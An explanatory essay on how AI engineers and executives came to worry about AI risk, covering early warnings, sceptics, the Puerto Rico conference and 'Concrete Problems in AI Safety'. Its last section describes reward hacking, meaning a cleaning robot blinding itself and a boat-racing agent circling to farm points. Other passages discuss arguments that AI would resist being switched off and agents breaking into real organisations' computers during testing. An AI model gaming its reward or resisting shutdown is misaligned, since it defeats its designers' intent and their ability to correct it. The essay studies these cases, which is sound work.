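# How AI industry engineers came to take AI risk seriously, and how this shaped safety research

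## The question, the people and the terms

Since about 2010, a growing number of the engineers and executives who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems have said that these systems could cause serious accidents, and some say the results could include human extinction. In 2023 technology executives joined hundreds of others in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects similar warnings from the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has called superintelligence, meaning AI far cleverer than any person, "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

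Few industries have leaders who talk this way about their own product, and observers disagree about why AI leaders do. Explaining how insiders came to their view requires looking at the evidence as well as at careers and money. The answer matters for safety research because worried insiders set up many of the teams, companies and funds behind it. It also matters to researchers outside the industry, who have had to decide how far to trust the warnings.

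### Terms

An AI accident is unintended harm caused by an AI system behaving differently than its designers meant, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used the word in much the same way in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, as when someone spreads a deepfake (a realistic fake video or recording) to disrupt an election. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, reported that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse had become usual, and argued that this division leaves out a good deal.

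Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. The death was still an accident, since nobody wanted it, but better vision software would not have prevented it, although commentators had first blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call such causes structural, because different engineers would have faced the same pressure.

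In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger went further and objected to the word "accident" itself. He thought it excuses developers who should have known better and makes an obvious risk sound unforeseeable. Several readers disagreed. Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes wanted a word for catastrophes that the people who switched on the system did not want, because newcomers tend to assume that any talk of AI catastrophe is about villains. The word "accident" seems worth keeping for Byrnes's purpose, as long as it describes only what people intended and leaves open who was at fault.

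Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by a large international group, says these intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A chatbot that flatters its users with false reassurance, when its developers meant it to inform them, is misaligned with the developers' aim even if the users enjoy it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers treat misalignment separately from mistakes, though both would be accidents in the older vocabulary. They expect ordinary engineering practice, such as testing, to prevent most severe harm from mistakes, and concentrate on misalignment and misuse.

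The "AGI" in that title stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. A single program that could do the work of a tax lawyer, a physicist and a translator as well as people do would come close to qualifying. Even the best chess program would not qualify, because it can do only one task.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) retells the best-known illustration, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory. That would be an accident, since nobody intended it. But people could also cause an existential catastrophe through misuse, and nearly all accidents are far smaller.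 An engineer who worries about AI accidents may therefore mean car crashes or extinction.

AI safety research aims to prevent accidents and other serious harm from AI systems, but people disagree about what it includes. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define it as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They find that many people in the field would accept this definition if asked, but in practice talk mainly about future catastrophes and treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal. The choice of definition affects who counts as an expert, whom governments listen to, and any estimate of how much safety research insiders have funded.

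### Insiders and outside researchers

An insider is someone who builds or has built AI systems at a company, or who runs, has run or founded such a company. An outside researcher is a scholar of AI, ethics or society who is not employed by a frontier company, meaning one that trains the most capable AI models of its time. The distinction depends on employment, not opinion, so a Google engineer who finds AI risk silly is still an insider. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the main AI textbook, is an outside researcher, although he has warned publicly about losing control of AI since 2013.

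Some people are hard to classify. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, lists Jaan Tallinn, who helped to build the calling service Skype, and Peter Thiel, who co-founded the payments company PayPal, as key funders of the early field. Both knew software and companies, but neither had made his money by building AI, and their concern did not come from watching an AI system go wrong, so it makes more sense to class them as donors. Elon Musk moved from outside the AI industry into it. He was warning about AI in 2014, before he helped to found OpenAI, and he now runs his own AI company, xAI.

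Academics who joined companies are harder to classify. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the three professors most closely associated with deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), left for Google and Facebook respectively around 2013. Both became insiders, but they brought views they had formed at universities. Paul Christiano was at Berkeley when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, later worked at OpenAI, and left around the start of 2021 to found a research organisation, the Alignment Research Center. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who both worked at universities, had a looser tie to OpenAI, which they thanked for institutional support. To interpret a statement by someone like this, one has to know where they worked at the time and who was funding them.

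### The field before 2012

Between about 2007 and 2012, most discussion of large-scale AI accidents took place at a few small institutes and on online forums. The oldest institute was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded in 2000. Burden et al. recount that its original mission was to build a safe advanced AI. It turned to the dangers of such a system only later, though nobody has established exactly when.

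Bostrom founded the second, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, in 2005. Sandberg (2024), a member of the institute, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that in the early years it had three salaried researchers besides the director, and that they did some of their research mainly to bring in money. Much of the early work dealt with the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a core subject around 2010, after Bostrom's chapter on AI grew too large for the book he was writing on existential risk. The institute hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. It had also started a group blog, *Overcoming Bias*, in November 2006. LessWrong, the forum where much of the argument then took place, grew out of that blog.

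This circle had early contact with industry. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference explicitly about AI, and Demis Hassabis, from the newly founded company DeepMind, spoke at it. His co-founder Shane Legg also spoke publicly about the danger that year. So at least some founders of DeepMind, which later became a frontier company, had encountered the arguments before it had any well-known results.

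Most AI researchers had either not encountered the arguments about AI risk or were unimpressed by them. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional body, convened a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future of the field. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about large-scale loss of control. The subgroup studying these questions suggested outreach to explain how unlikely such outcomes were. Yet its members also wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave, to minimize unexpected outcomes, which was a modest version of the research that people worried about AI risk were asking for.

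Krueger describes a different kind of indifference in *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of his years of arguing with colleagues. In 2013 he joined the University of Montreal, then one of the leading centres for deep learning. He expected that the experts there had good reasons not to worry about extinction, were looking forward to humanity's replacement, or "hadn't really thought about it". He found that most hadn't. When he said over drinks that a superhuman AI would "eat the earth", the others at the table looked at him as if he were crazy. This is one campaigner's memory of one laboratory, written down more than ten years later. Still, deep learning was a fringe topic when he took it up, and researchers who had only just got their systems to work had little reason to ask what would happen if those systems became too capable.

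### Timeline, 2010 to 2026

Most of these dates are in *Timeline of AI safety*.

- 2010: Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London.
- 2012: AlexNet, a deep neural network, wins the leading image-recognition contest.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- 2015: Musk, Altman and others found OpenAI.
- 2016: Amodei and colleagues publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
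- 2017: Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, gives OpenAI $30 million.
- 2021: Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic.
- 2022: OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT.
- 2023: Executives and researchers sign the statement on extinction.
- 2024: The press reports a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers to the US securities regulator.
- 2026: Bengio and colleagues publish the second International AI Safety Report.

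### Three explanations of insiders' concern

The simplest explanation is that insiders were persuaded by an argument they heard or something they saw. If so, there should be people on record as unworried before some date and worried after it, and the change should follow a book, a technical result or a failure. About five years after co-chairing the sceptical panel, Bart Selman described roughly this kind of shift in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of lecture slides that reported a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. He attributed it mainly to machines finally beginning to see and hear, which meant that older methods of planning and reasoning could work on real input. However, he gave no count, and the change he described was in how fast researchers thought AI was coming, which does not mean they thought it was dangerous.

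Selection means that people who were already worried chose to enter the industry. Their concern should then predate their jobs and be concentrated in companies founded because of it. Selection can also make it look as if a company's employees have changed their minds when none of them have. For example, if 10 of a company's 100 employees are worried and it hires 100 more, of whom 60 are worried, the worried share rises from 10 to 35 per cent. Krueger is an example of selection, although he went into a university rather than a company. By his own count in *Diary of a Doomer*, he was the second person to enter AI largely out of fear of human extinction, after Owain Evans. But persuasion also played a part. He had thought human-like AI was at least a century away until he watched Hinton's online course in late 2012, and afterwards he thought it was a couple of decades away.

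The third explanation, interest, is that insiders benefit from voicing worry. Describing AI as enormously dangerous also implies that it is enormously powerful, which may attract investors and recruits, and it may win a company a say in writing the rules. If so, insiders should speak up when doing so is easy or profitable, and go quiet when it would delay a product or help to pass a law that binds them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) addresses the charge that talk of existential risk feeds hype and lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation. On hype, it proposes a simpler sequence, in which ChatGPT brought in attention and money, and the faster development that followed raised concern. Krueger, in the second part of *Diary of a Doomer*, rejects the idea of a corporate scam because AI safety existed before DeepMind,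 OpenAI and Anthropic did. He is right about the dates, which rule out the claim that these companies invented the worry, but the companies could still have found it useful.

All three explanations can be partly true, even of one person. A book may convince a student, who joins a company for that reason, rises to run it, and then finds that the conviction helps in dealings with investors and legislators. Its usefulness need not make the conviction less sincere. The question is which explanation accounts for more of the concern, in which people and when. Some kinds of evidence are much better than others for answering it.

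Public statements are dated, so they can show whether someone's view changed and what happened just before. They are weak evidence about self-interest, because speakers know who is listening. Private emails and sworn testimony are better evidence about it, though founders also have to win over co-founders and donors in private. Engineers' records of failures in their own systems show whether they had seen anything that could have persuaded them. Companies' founding documents, hiring histories and grant records are the most useful sources for separating selection from persuasion, because they can show whether the worry or the job came first. Surveys can reveal a trend, but two surveys of different people cannot show whether individuals changed their minds or the group's membership changed.

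Concern about AI risk is hardest to attribute to commercial interest when the speaker loses something by voicing it. An employee who resigns and gives up shares, or who goes to a regulator despite a restrictive contract, is probably not doing it for the company's benefit. Such an act shows that the concern is sincere, but not whether the employee brought it to the job or learned it there.

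## What industry researchers said in public before 2016

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, gave an early warning from inside the computer industry. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which he looked forward to people becoming one with robots. Joy had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, but Kurzweil, whom he respected, was telling him that they were near. As he read, Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers.

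Joy worried mainly that a robot, an engineered microbe or a nanotechnological machine might make more of itself, whereas a bomb goes off only once. People would need only knowledge to build one, so individuals or small groups could cause accidents and abuses that had once required large facilities and rare materials. Joy knew about runaway copying from 25 years of work on computer networks, where at worst it brought a network down. But he wrote of his early career that he "saw no robots here, or anywhere near". He had been alarmed by a conversation and a book rather than by anything he had built. Kurzweil (2000) replied that the warnings were not entirely new and had drawn attention because of Joy's credibility.

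AI researchers were calmer. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened the panel that was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. It met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975. Horvitz and Selman thought the two meetings were only partly comparable, because the biologists had urgently needed to deal with fast-moving work, whereas AI researchers openly called their own field's progress somewhat disappointing. The panel found misuse easier to imagine, such as malware that learns about its victims over a long period, and favoured research on defences before any criminal tried it. Selman later recalled that the warnings about AI risk had come from outside the field and that the panel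 had found them too alarmist. The researchers were calm largely because progress was slow, so faster progress could be expected to make them more concerned.

### Shane Legg's answers of 2011

In 2011, about a year after he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg answered eight questions that a LessWrong contributor was emailing to AI researchers. Asked when human-level AI would arrive if no global catastrophe halted progress, he gave a 10 per cent chance by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050.

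Legg told Time in 2023 that he had settled on the middle date more than two decades earlier, while working as a software engineer, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The same book that frightened Joy led Legg to return to university, where he began a doctorate on machine intelligence in 2003. He was also worried about the risk before he co-founded DeepMind. His 2008 thesis, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, ended by saying that careful preparation for superintelligent machines might avert disaster. Legg is therefore good evidence for selection, although Kurzweil's book had persuaded him first.

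Legg was also asked for the probability of human extinction as a result of "badly done AI". He said this depended on the definitions, since he expected humanity to die out eventually and technology to play a part. For extinction within about a year of human-level AI he wrote "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. This range is so wide that he came close to not answering. He also did not say whether it assumed, as the question did, that the AI had been built badly, so it may not be his overall estimate of the risk.

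He was firmer about priorities, calling AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He thought prolonged human suffering was unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would probably do it efficiently. He expected the human team that understood a human-level system to scale it up before the machine was likely to improve itself, whereas in the usual story the machine makes itself superhuman within days. He thought self-improvement might then go very fast or run into sharply diminishing returns.

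Another question was whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build it. Legg called this "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it, and he expected abstract analysis of the dangers to be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI. A LessWrong reader objected that understanding a design is different from building it, so researchers could verify that a class of designs was safe before exploring it. The objection seems right in principle, but in 2011 nobody had a design for human-level AI to verify. Legg's position also suited him as the founder of a company that meant to build AGI, though it could still be correct.

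Legg wanted much more money spent on the risks, but thought the main obstacle was cultural. He predicted that serious study would stay on the fringe until people expected human-level AI in their own lifetimes. He also feared that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race. By this reasoning, publicity could make the problem worse, which suggests that he wasn't raising the risks to profit from publicity.

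Telling a small forum that DeepMind's product might kill everyone may have been more useful for finding recruits than customers. Legg told Time that he would talk to job applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and what risks it posed, to see how they reacted, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, who became DeepMind's chief operating officer, said that her conversations with him led her to worry about her children's future. Such interviews could filter out people who would not take the subject seriously and persuade undecided applicants.

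### How Jaan Tallinn was persuaded

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who became a donor, gave a more detailed account of changing his mind. He had sold his Skype shares and was looking for something to do when, in 2007, he found an online essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the end of human civilisation. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, he wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's other writings, more than 1,000 pieces, and put them on his phone in chronological order. He spent most of a year reading them. Then he emailed Yudkowsky to say he agreed and wanted to help, and the two met for four hours in a Californian café.

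In Effective Altruism Global's *Jaan Tallinn Fireside Chat (2018)*, Tallinn said he approached arguments as a programmer, looking for bugs and giving an argument some probability if he found none. The argument that moved him most was recursive self-improvement, the process behind the intelligence explosion that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. Tallinn pictured a laboratory accident in which researchers train a system to improve how it learns, then find that they can no longer turn it off. By 2018 he also gave some weight to another scenario, in which AI systems reach human level without understanding themselves. There would be no sudden takeoff in that case, but humans would no longer be the best planners on the planet.

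Failing to find a bug in this argument is weaker support than it sounds, because nobody in 2007 could test the argument the way a programmer tests code. Tallinn himself said that programmers can run their code and see whether it works, when he explained how programming had made him humble about his own predictions.

Tallinn also knew that his name counted for more than his reasoning. Programming had given him what he called a "brand", and he used it to support arguments from people whom others would not take seriously. The best-documented case is that of the philosopher Huw Price. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) recalled sharing a taxi in 2011 with Tallinn, who put his own chance of dying in an AI-related accident as high as that of dying from heart disease or cancer. Price already knew the argument about an intelligence explosion, but he had not met anyone "with their feet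 so firmly on the ground in the software business" who treated it as pressing. The software experience that impressed him was in internet telephony, which has little to do with machine learning. Price never became quite as pessimistic as Tallinn, but the two of them and the astronomer Martin Rees later founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge.

### Elon Musk, Sam Altman and *Superintelligence*

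Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and gave people worried about AI a book to recommend. On 2 August 2014 Elon Musk told his Twitter followers that it was worth reading and that AI was "Potentially more dangerous than nukes". That October, answering an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he said of AI that "we are summoning the demon" (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*). Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports that in the same answer he guessed that AI was probably the biggest existential threat and said he was "increasingly inclined" to want regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international.

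Musk gave less of an argument than Legg or Tallinn, and instead appealed to what he had seen. In a comment on the website Edge, he wrote that people without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" had no idea how fast AI was moving. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. The comment was deleted, but International Business Times reprinted it in *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*. Outsiders could not check his claim about the pace of AI, and his prediction is too vague to test. Musk did have some access as an investor. Silicon UK reported that he told his interviewer at MIT he had put money into AI research to keep an eye on it rather than for a commercial return.

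Sam Altman wrote at greater length in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, the early 2015 blog post that contains his line about the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He was then president of Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups, and had not yet co-founded OpenAI. He thought a superhuman system was more likely to wipe people out through indifference than through malice. It would be pursuing some other goal, and most goals could make use of the resources people use. He compared this to people washing their hands, which they do without any ill will towards bacteria.

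AI developers usually give a program a "fitness function", a measure that the program is designed to maximise. As a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, Altman had learned that programs often maximise it in ways nobody predicted. He added that survival would be a useful subgoal for many fitness functions, even if no programmer specified it. He admitted that the field had made little progress on learning and creativity, but thought these might emerge from a few simple algorithms run with enough computing power. In that case, progress could look slow and then suddenly "go vertical".

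In his second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked governments to regulate superhuman AI. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates the post to the first week of March. Altman distinguished deliberate misuse from the "accident" of a system acting unpredictably, and he wanted companies to show regulators their current capabilities from time to time. He suggested that, beyond some threshold, the rules might confine development to computers cut off from any network and require a person to approve each round of self-improvement. He doubted that such rules would stop anything but honest errors, because people would always be the weak link. In the acknowledgements he thanked "Dario Amodei (especially Dario)", Holden Karnofsky, who would later direct large grants to AI safety, and Luke Muehlhauser, who was about to leave his post as head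 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). So Altman, the future head of OpenAI, and Amodei, the future head of Anthropic, were already discussing the subject a year before Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

These people reached similar conclusions for different reasons. Joy feared technology that could replicate itself, and Tallinn feared AI that could improve itself. Legg's concern rested largely on a forecast of when human-level AI would arrive, and Musk's on the rapid progress he thought he had seen. Only Altman mentioned programs that had done something their makers did not intend, in one sentence and without an example. The early public case for concern was about future machines, which is one reason engineers working on current ones found it easy to dismiss.

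Joy, Legg and Tallinn were worried years before *Superintelligence* was published, so the book cannot explain their concern. Its influence on the later speakers is easier to see. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* describes Musk's remarks, and similar ones by the physicist Stephen Hawking, as seeming heavily informed by the book. Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the subject, and his argument about indifference and subgoals is close to Bostrom's. But neither Musk nor Altman described himself as unworried before reading it, so the book may have helped them express a concern they already had.

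### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

From 2 to 5 January 2015, about 80 people met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss the future of AI. The Future of Life Institute, a new organisation that Tallinn had co-founded, hosted the meeting, and Tallinn helped to pay for it. According to the programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), five of the eleven members of the scientific organising committee worked for technology companies: DeepMind's three founders, Horvitz of Microsoft and Peter Norvig of Google. Musk, Bostrom, Selman and Tallinn spoke in a session on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction, and Legg and Yudkowsky sat on its panel. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI that December, is in the group photograph.

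The organisers barred reporters and forbade participants to share one another's remarks without permission. These rules probably made it easier for people who were worried about their reputations to speak freely. They also make the meeting's best-known product, an open letter, a poor guide to what anyone there believed.

A 2015 open letter described research on making AI "robust and beneficial" as important and timely, and did not mention extinction. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers were among the first to sign, including DeepMind's founders, Horvitz, Norvig and other Google staff. By the time the AAAI's magazine printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), nearly 7,000 people had signed. Yudkowsky signed it, but someone who thought superintelligence was centuries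 away could also have done so in good conscience. The letter is good evidence that asking for safety research had become respectable, but the number of signatures doesn't show how many signatories feared a catastrophe.

### Scott Alexander's list

Journalists, meanwhile, were describing the people worried about AI as outsiders to the field. Articles in *Popular Science* and elsewhere contrasted Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates with "genuine" AI researchers, who supposedly knew better. These articles tended to quote the same few sceptics. In May 2015 Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Slate Star Codex, with a list of AI researchers who had expressed concern about the risks.

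To get on the list, a person had to work in AI or machine learning and be either a full professor with many highly cited papers or a respected scientist at a big company. They also had to have made several strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". The list included ten living researchers, along with Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

That rule is good enough to refute the claim that no real AI researcher was worried, which takes only one counterexample. One of the ten, David McAllester, had sat on Horvitz's panel, and he called self-improving machines an "incredibly dangerous scenario". But because of the "and/or" in the rule, a person could qualify by expecting superhuman machines soon without worrying about them, as the roboticist Hans Moravec did. He welcomed robots as humanity's heirs. Alexander looked for people who held the view, with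 help from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, and did not count those who didn't hold it, so his list can't show what share of researchers agreed. The list is even weaker evidence about industry, since Legg was the only one of the ten then working at a big AI company.

A reader of the blog suggested that people who believe in superintelligence may be more likely to study AI, just as astronomers who hope to find life on Mars are more likely to study Mars. Alexander replied that if critics dismissed AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant, they would have nobody left to trust. Another reader answered that both groups might really be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is logically correct, but it applies equally to the sceptics, who had also chosen their field and been quoted for their opinions. AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*, a later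 collection of such statements, warns readers to expect strong selection bias both in who is quoted and in which of their statements are included.

### Insiders who disagreed

Andrew Ng had built AI at Google and was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. He had also served on Horvitz's panel, according to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, reported his side of a debate in December 2015 at the main machine-learning conference, then called NIPS. Ng compared worrying about human-level AI to worrying about the difficulties of travelling to the star system Alpha Centauri. He thought progress might stall for years or decades, as it had before, and that unemployment was the bigger challenge. His argument about priorities depended on human-level AI being very distant. Ng could not prove this, just as Legg could not prove his date of 2028.

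Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, shared Ng's view of the timing. He also said at the same debate that people do bad things to one another because of basic instincts, which AI systems would not have, and that he could think of no reason to build in an instinct for self-preservation. This is a sound reply to films in which robots come to hate us, but it does not address Altman's argument that a system would protect itself even if nobody built that instinct in, because it could not reach its goal if someone switched it off. Whether real systems would behave like that was the central technical disagreement, and in 2015 neither side had much evidence.

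LeCun also feared exaggeration. In 2013 he had written that "Hype killed AI four times in the last five decades", referring to the cuts to research budgets that follow disappointment. But he also said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and far off, people should think about it and design precautions, as the bioethics panels of the 1970s had done before genetic engineering was in wide use. Alexander concluded from such remarks that sceptics and believers disagreed mainly about when to start preparing. That fits what LeCun said then, but his opposition later hardened. In 2019, according to statements collected by AI Impacts, he denied that there was a high risk of accidentally building an existential threat. In March 2023 he called the alignment problem "ridiculously overblown", and in April he opposed a proposed pause in training large systems, saying that governments should regulate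 products and leave research alone.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, tried to persuade Musk that AI was less dangerous than he feared. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) describes a dinner at Zuckerberg's house on 19 November 2014 at which Facebook's executives and researchers, including LeCun, failed to convince Musk. LeCun recalled Musk telling them, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." In 2017 Zuckerberg publicly called such warnings "pretty irresponsible", arguing that alarm so early could deprive people of the benefits of self-driving cars and better health care. Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Yet in 2018 Zuckerberg told Congress that many of Facebook's AI systems made decisions "in ways that people don't really understand", which is close to what worried engineers were saying about unpredictability.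 Demis Hassabis of DeepMind told Metz that he found both men's views extreme.

### Reading motives from public statements

Reassurance about AI, like alarm, could serve a company's interests. It might keep regulators away from Facebook and Baidu and keep their customers from becoming frightened. A critic who explains Musk's warnings by his interests has to allow the same explanation for Zuckerberg's optimism.

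Speakers' actions around the time of a statement are more informative than its wording. A few weeks after the dinner in Palo Alto, Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. He may have thought driving software was harmless compared with superintelligence, or his fear may not have extended to his own companies. Altman's second post called for "lots of funding" for groups that complied with his proposed rules, and nine months later he helped to launch a laboratory devoted to safe AI. He could have done this out of sincere concern or because he was trying to build support for a venture. Tallinn invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic, as Hsu notes in *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, but he was worried before either company existed.

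Stuart Russell wrote, in a remark Alexander quoted, that senior colleagues who had never shown concern in public were telling him privately that the issue was serious. If so, silence before 2015 is poor evidence that a researcher was unworried, and a warning from those years deserves extra weight because it put the speaker's reputation at risk. Legg gave his extinction estimate in 2011 to a forum that most of his profession had never heard of. Four years later he could argue for early safety research on stage at the field's main conference, and Ng, who disagreed with him about the urgency, said he was glad somebody was studying the ethics of AI, though he did not want to spend his own time on it.

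## Failures that engineers saw in their own systems

In 2015 neither Altman nor LeCun could point to a system that settled whether AI would try to protect itself. Over the next eleven years, engineers recorded more and more cases in which their own systems pursued goals in ways nobody wanted. An early case was comic, but in 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of real organisations while two companies were testing them. By then an engineer could worry about AI accidents without accepting any forecast about superintelligence.

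### Five problems for a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June 2016. Its six authors were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group; John Schulman of OpenAI; Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford; and Paul Christiano of Berkeley. Amodei and colleagues defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge when engineers give a machine-learning system the wrong objective, take too little care over how it learns, or make some other mistake in building it, and engineers could correct any of these mistakes.

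The objective is a formula that scores how well the system is doing. In reinforcement learning, the method that concerned the authors most, an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts so as to collect more reward in future. Training responds to that number, whatever the designers had in mind. The authors used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to show five ways in which this could go wrong:

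- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, and its objective covers only the cleaning.
- Reward hacking: the designers reward the robot for an office free of mess, so it switches off its own vision and finds none.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask people about every object it picks up.
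- Safe exploration: the robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it must never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: the robot learned its habits in an office, and they may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Even the vase is hard to protect. A designer can subtract points for breaking it, but an office contains too many fragile things to list. Subtracting points for any change to the room would give the robot a reason to stop other people from moving things. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot carrying a heavy box, since suddenly letting go could also do damage.

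"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" made the subject respectable to working engineers partly by leaving out superintelligence. The paper argued that accidents could be discussed without extreme scenarios, which could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". It proposed experiments that researchers could run at once, connected them to a large existing literature, and said that AI would probably be overwhelmingly good for humanity. An engineer who agreed with Andrew Ng that human-level AI was as remote as Alpha Centauri could still want to keep a robot from knocking over vases.

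Later papers continued to draw on the list. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called the work a "landmark paper", and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the cleaning robot example eight years after the list appeared. But researchers could work on the listed problems without fearing human extinction, just as they could sign the 2015 open letter without that fear.

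The robot was also fictional, so the examples were not evidence that such failures had happened. Amodei and colleagues suggested that real cases were scarce because an agent might have to be "quite sophisticated" before it could hack its reward in a dangerous way. They expected the problems to grow as agents worked in more complex settings and acted directly on the world, whereas a system that only makes recommendations can usually do little harm.

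### The boat-racing agent

Six months later Amodei, by then at OpenAI, and his colleague Jack Clark described a real case of reward hacking in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The team had assumed that the score would reflect the players' goal, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

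The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. On average, it scored 20 per cent higher than human players.

A calculation with invented numbers shows when circling scores more than finishing. A boat that completes the course hits 20 targets worth 10 points each and gets a 100-point bonus, for a total of 300 points, and its game then ends. A boat in the lagoon hits three targets in each 12-second circle, which scores 30 points. It matches the finishing boat's score after ten circles, or 120 seconds. If the game allows 300 seconds, it completes 25 circles and scores 750. In general, if finishing scores F points and one circle scores c points in t seconds, circling scores more once the game lasts longer than F ×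 t / c seconds.

A larger bonus for finishing is an unreliable fix because the bonus needed grows with the length of the game, from more than 550 points in the 300-second game to more than 1,300 in a 600-second game. A better fix is to give the boat points for moving forward along the course and take them back when it moves backward, so that a full circle earns nothing. Researchers call such a reward "potential-based". Google DeepMind (2020) used the boat to illustrate how intermediate rewards without this property can change which behaviour scores best.

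A fault can also stay hidden until an agent becomes skilful. In the invented example, an agent that needs 50 seconds for each circle completes only six in 300 seconds and scores 180, so it would do better to finish the race. If it learns to circle in 12 seconds, it scores more by circling than by finishing, although nobody has changed the rules. Improving an agent's skill can therefore make its behaviour worse by its designers' standards.

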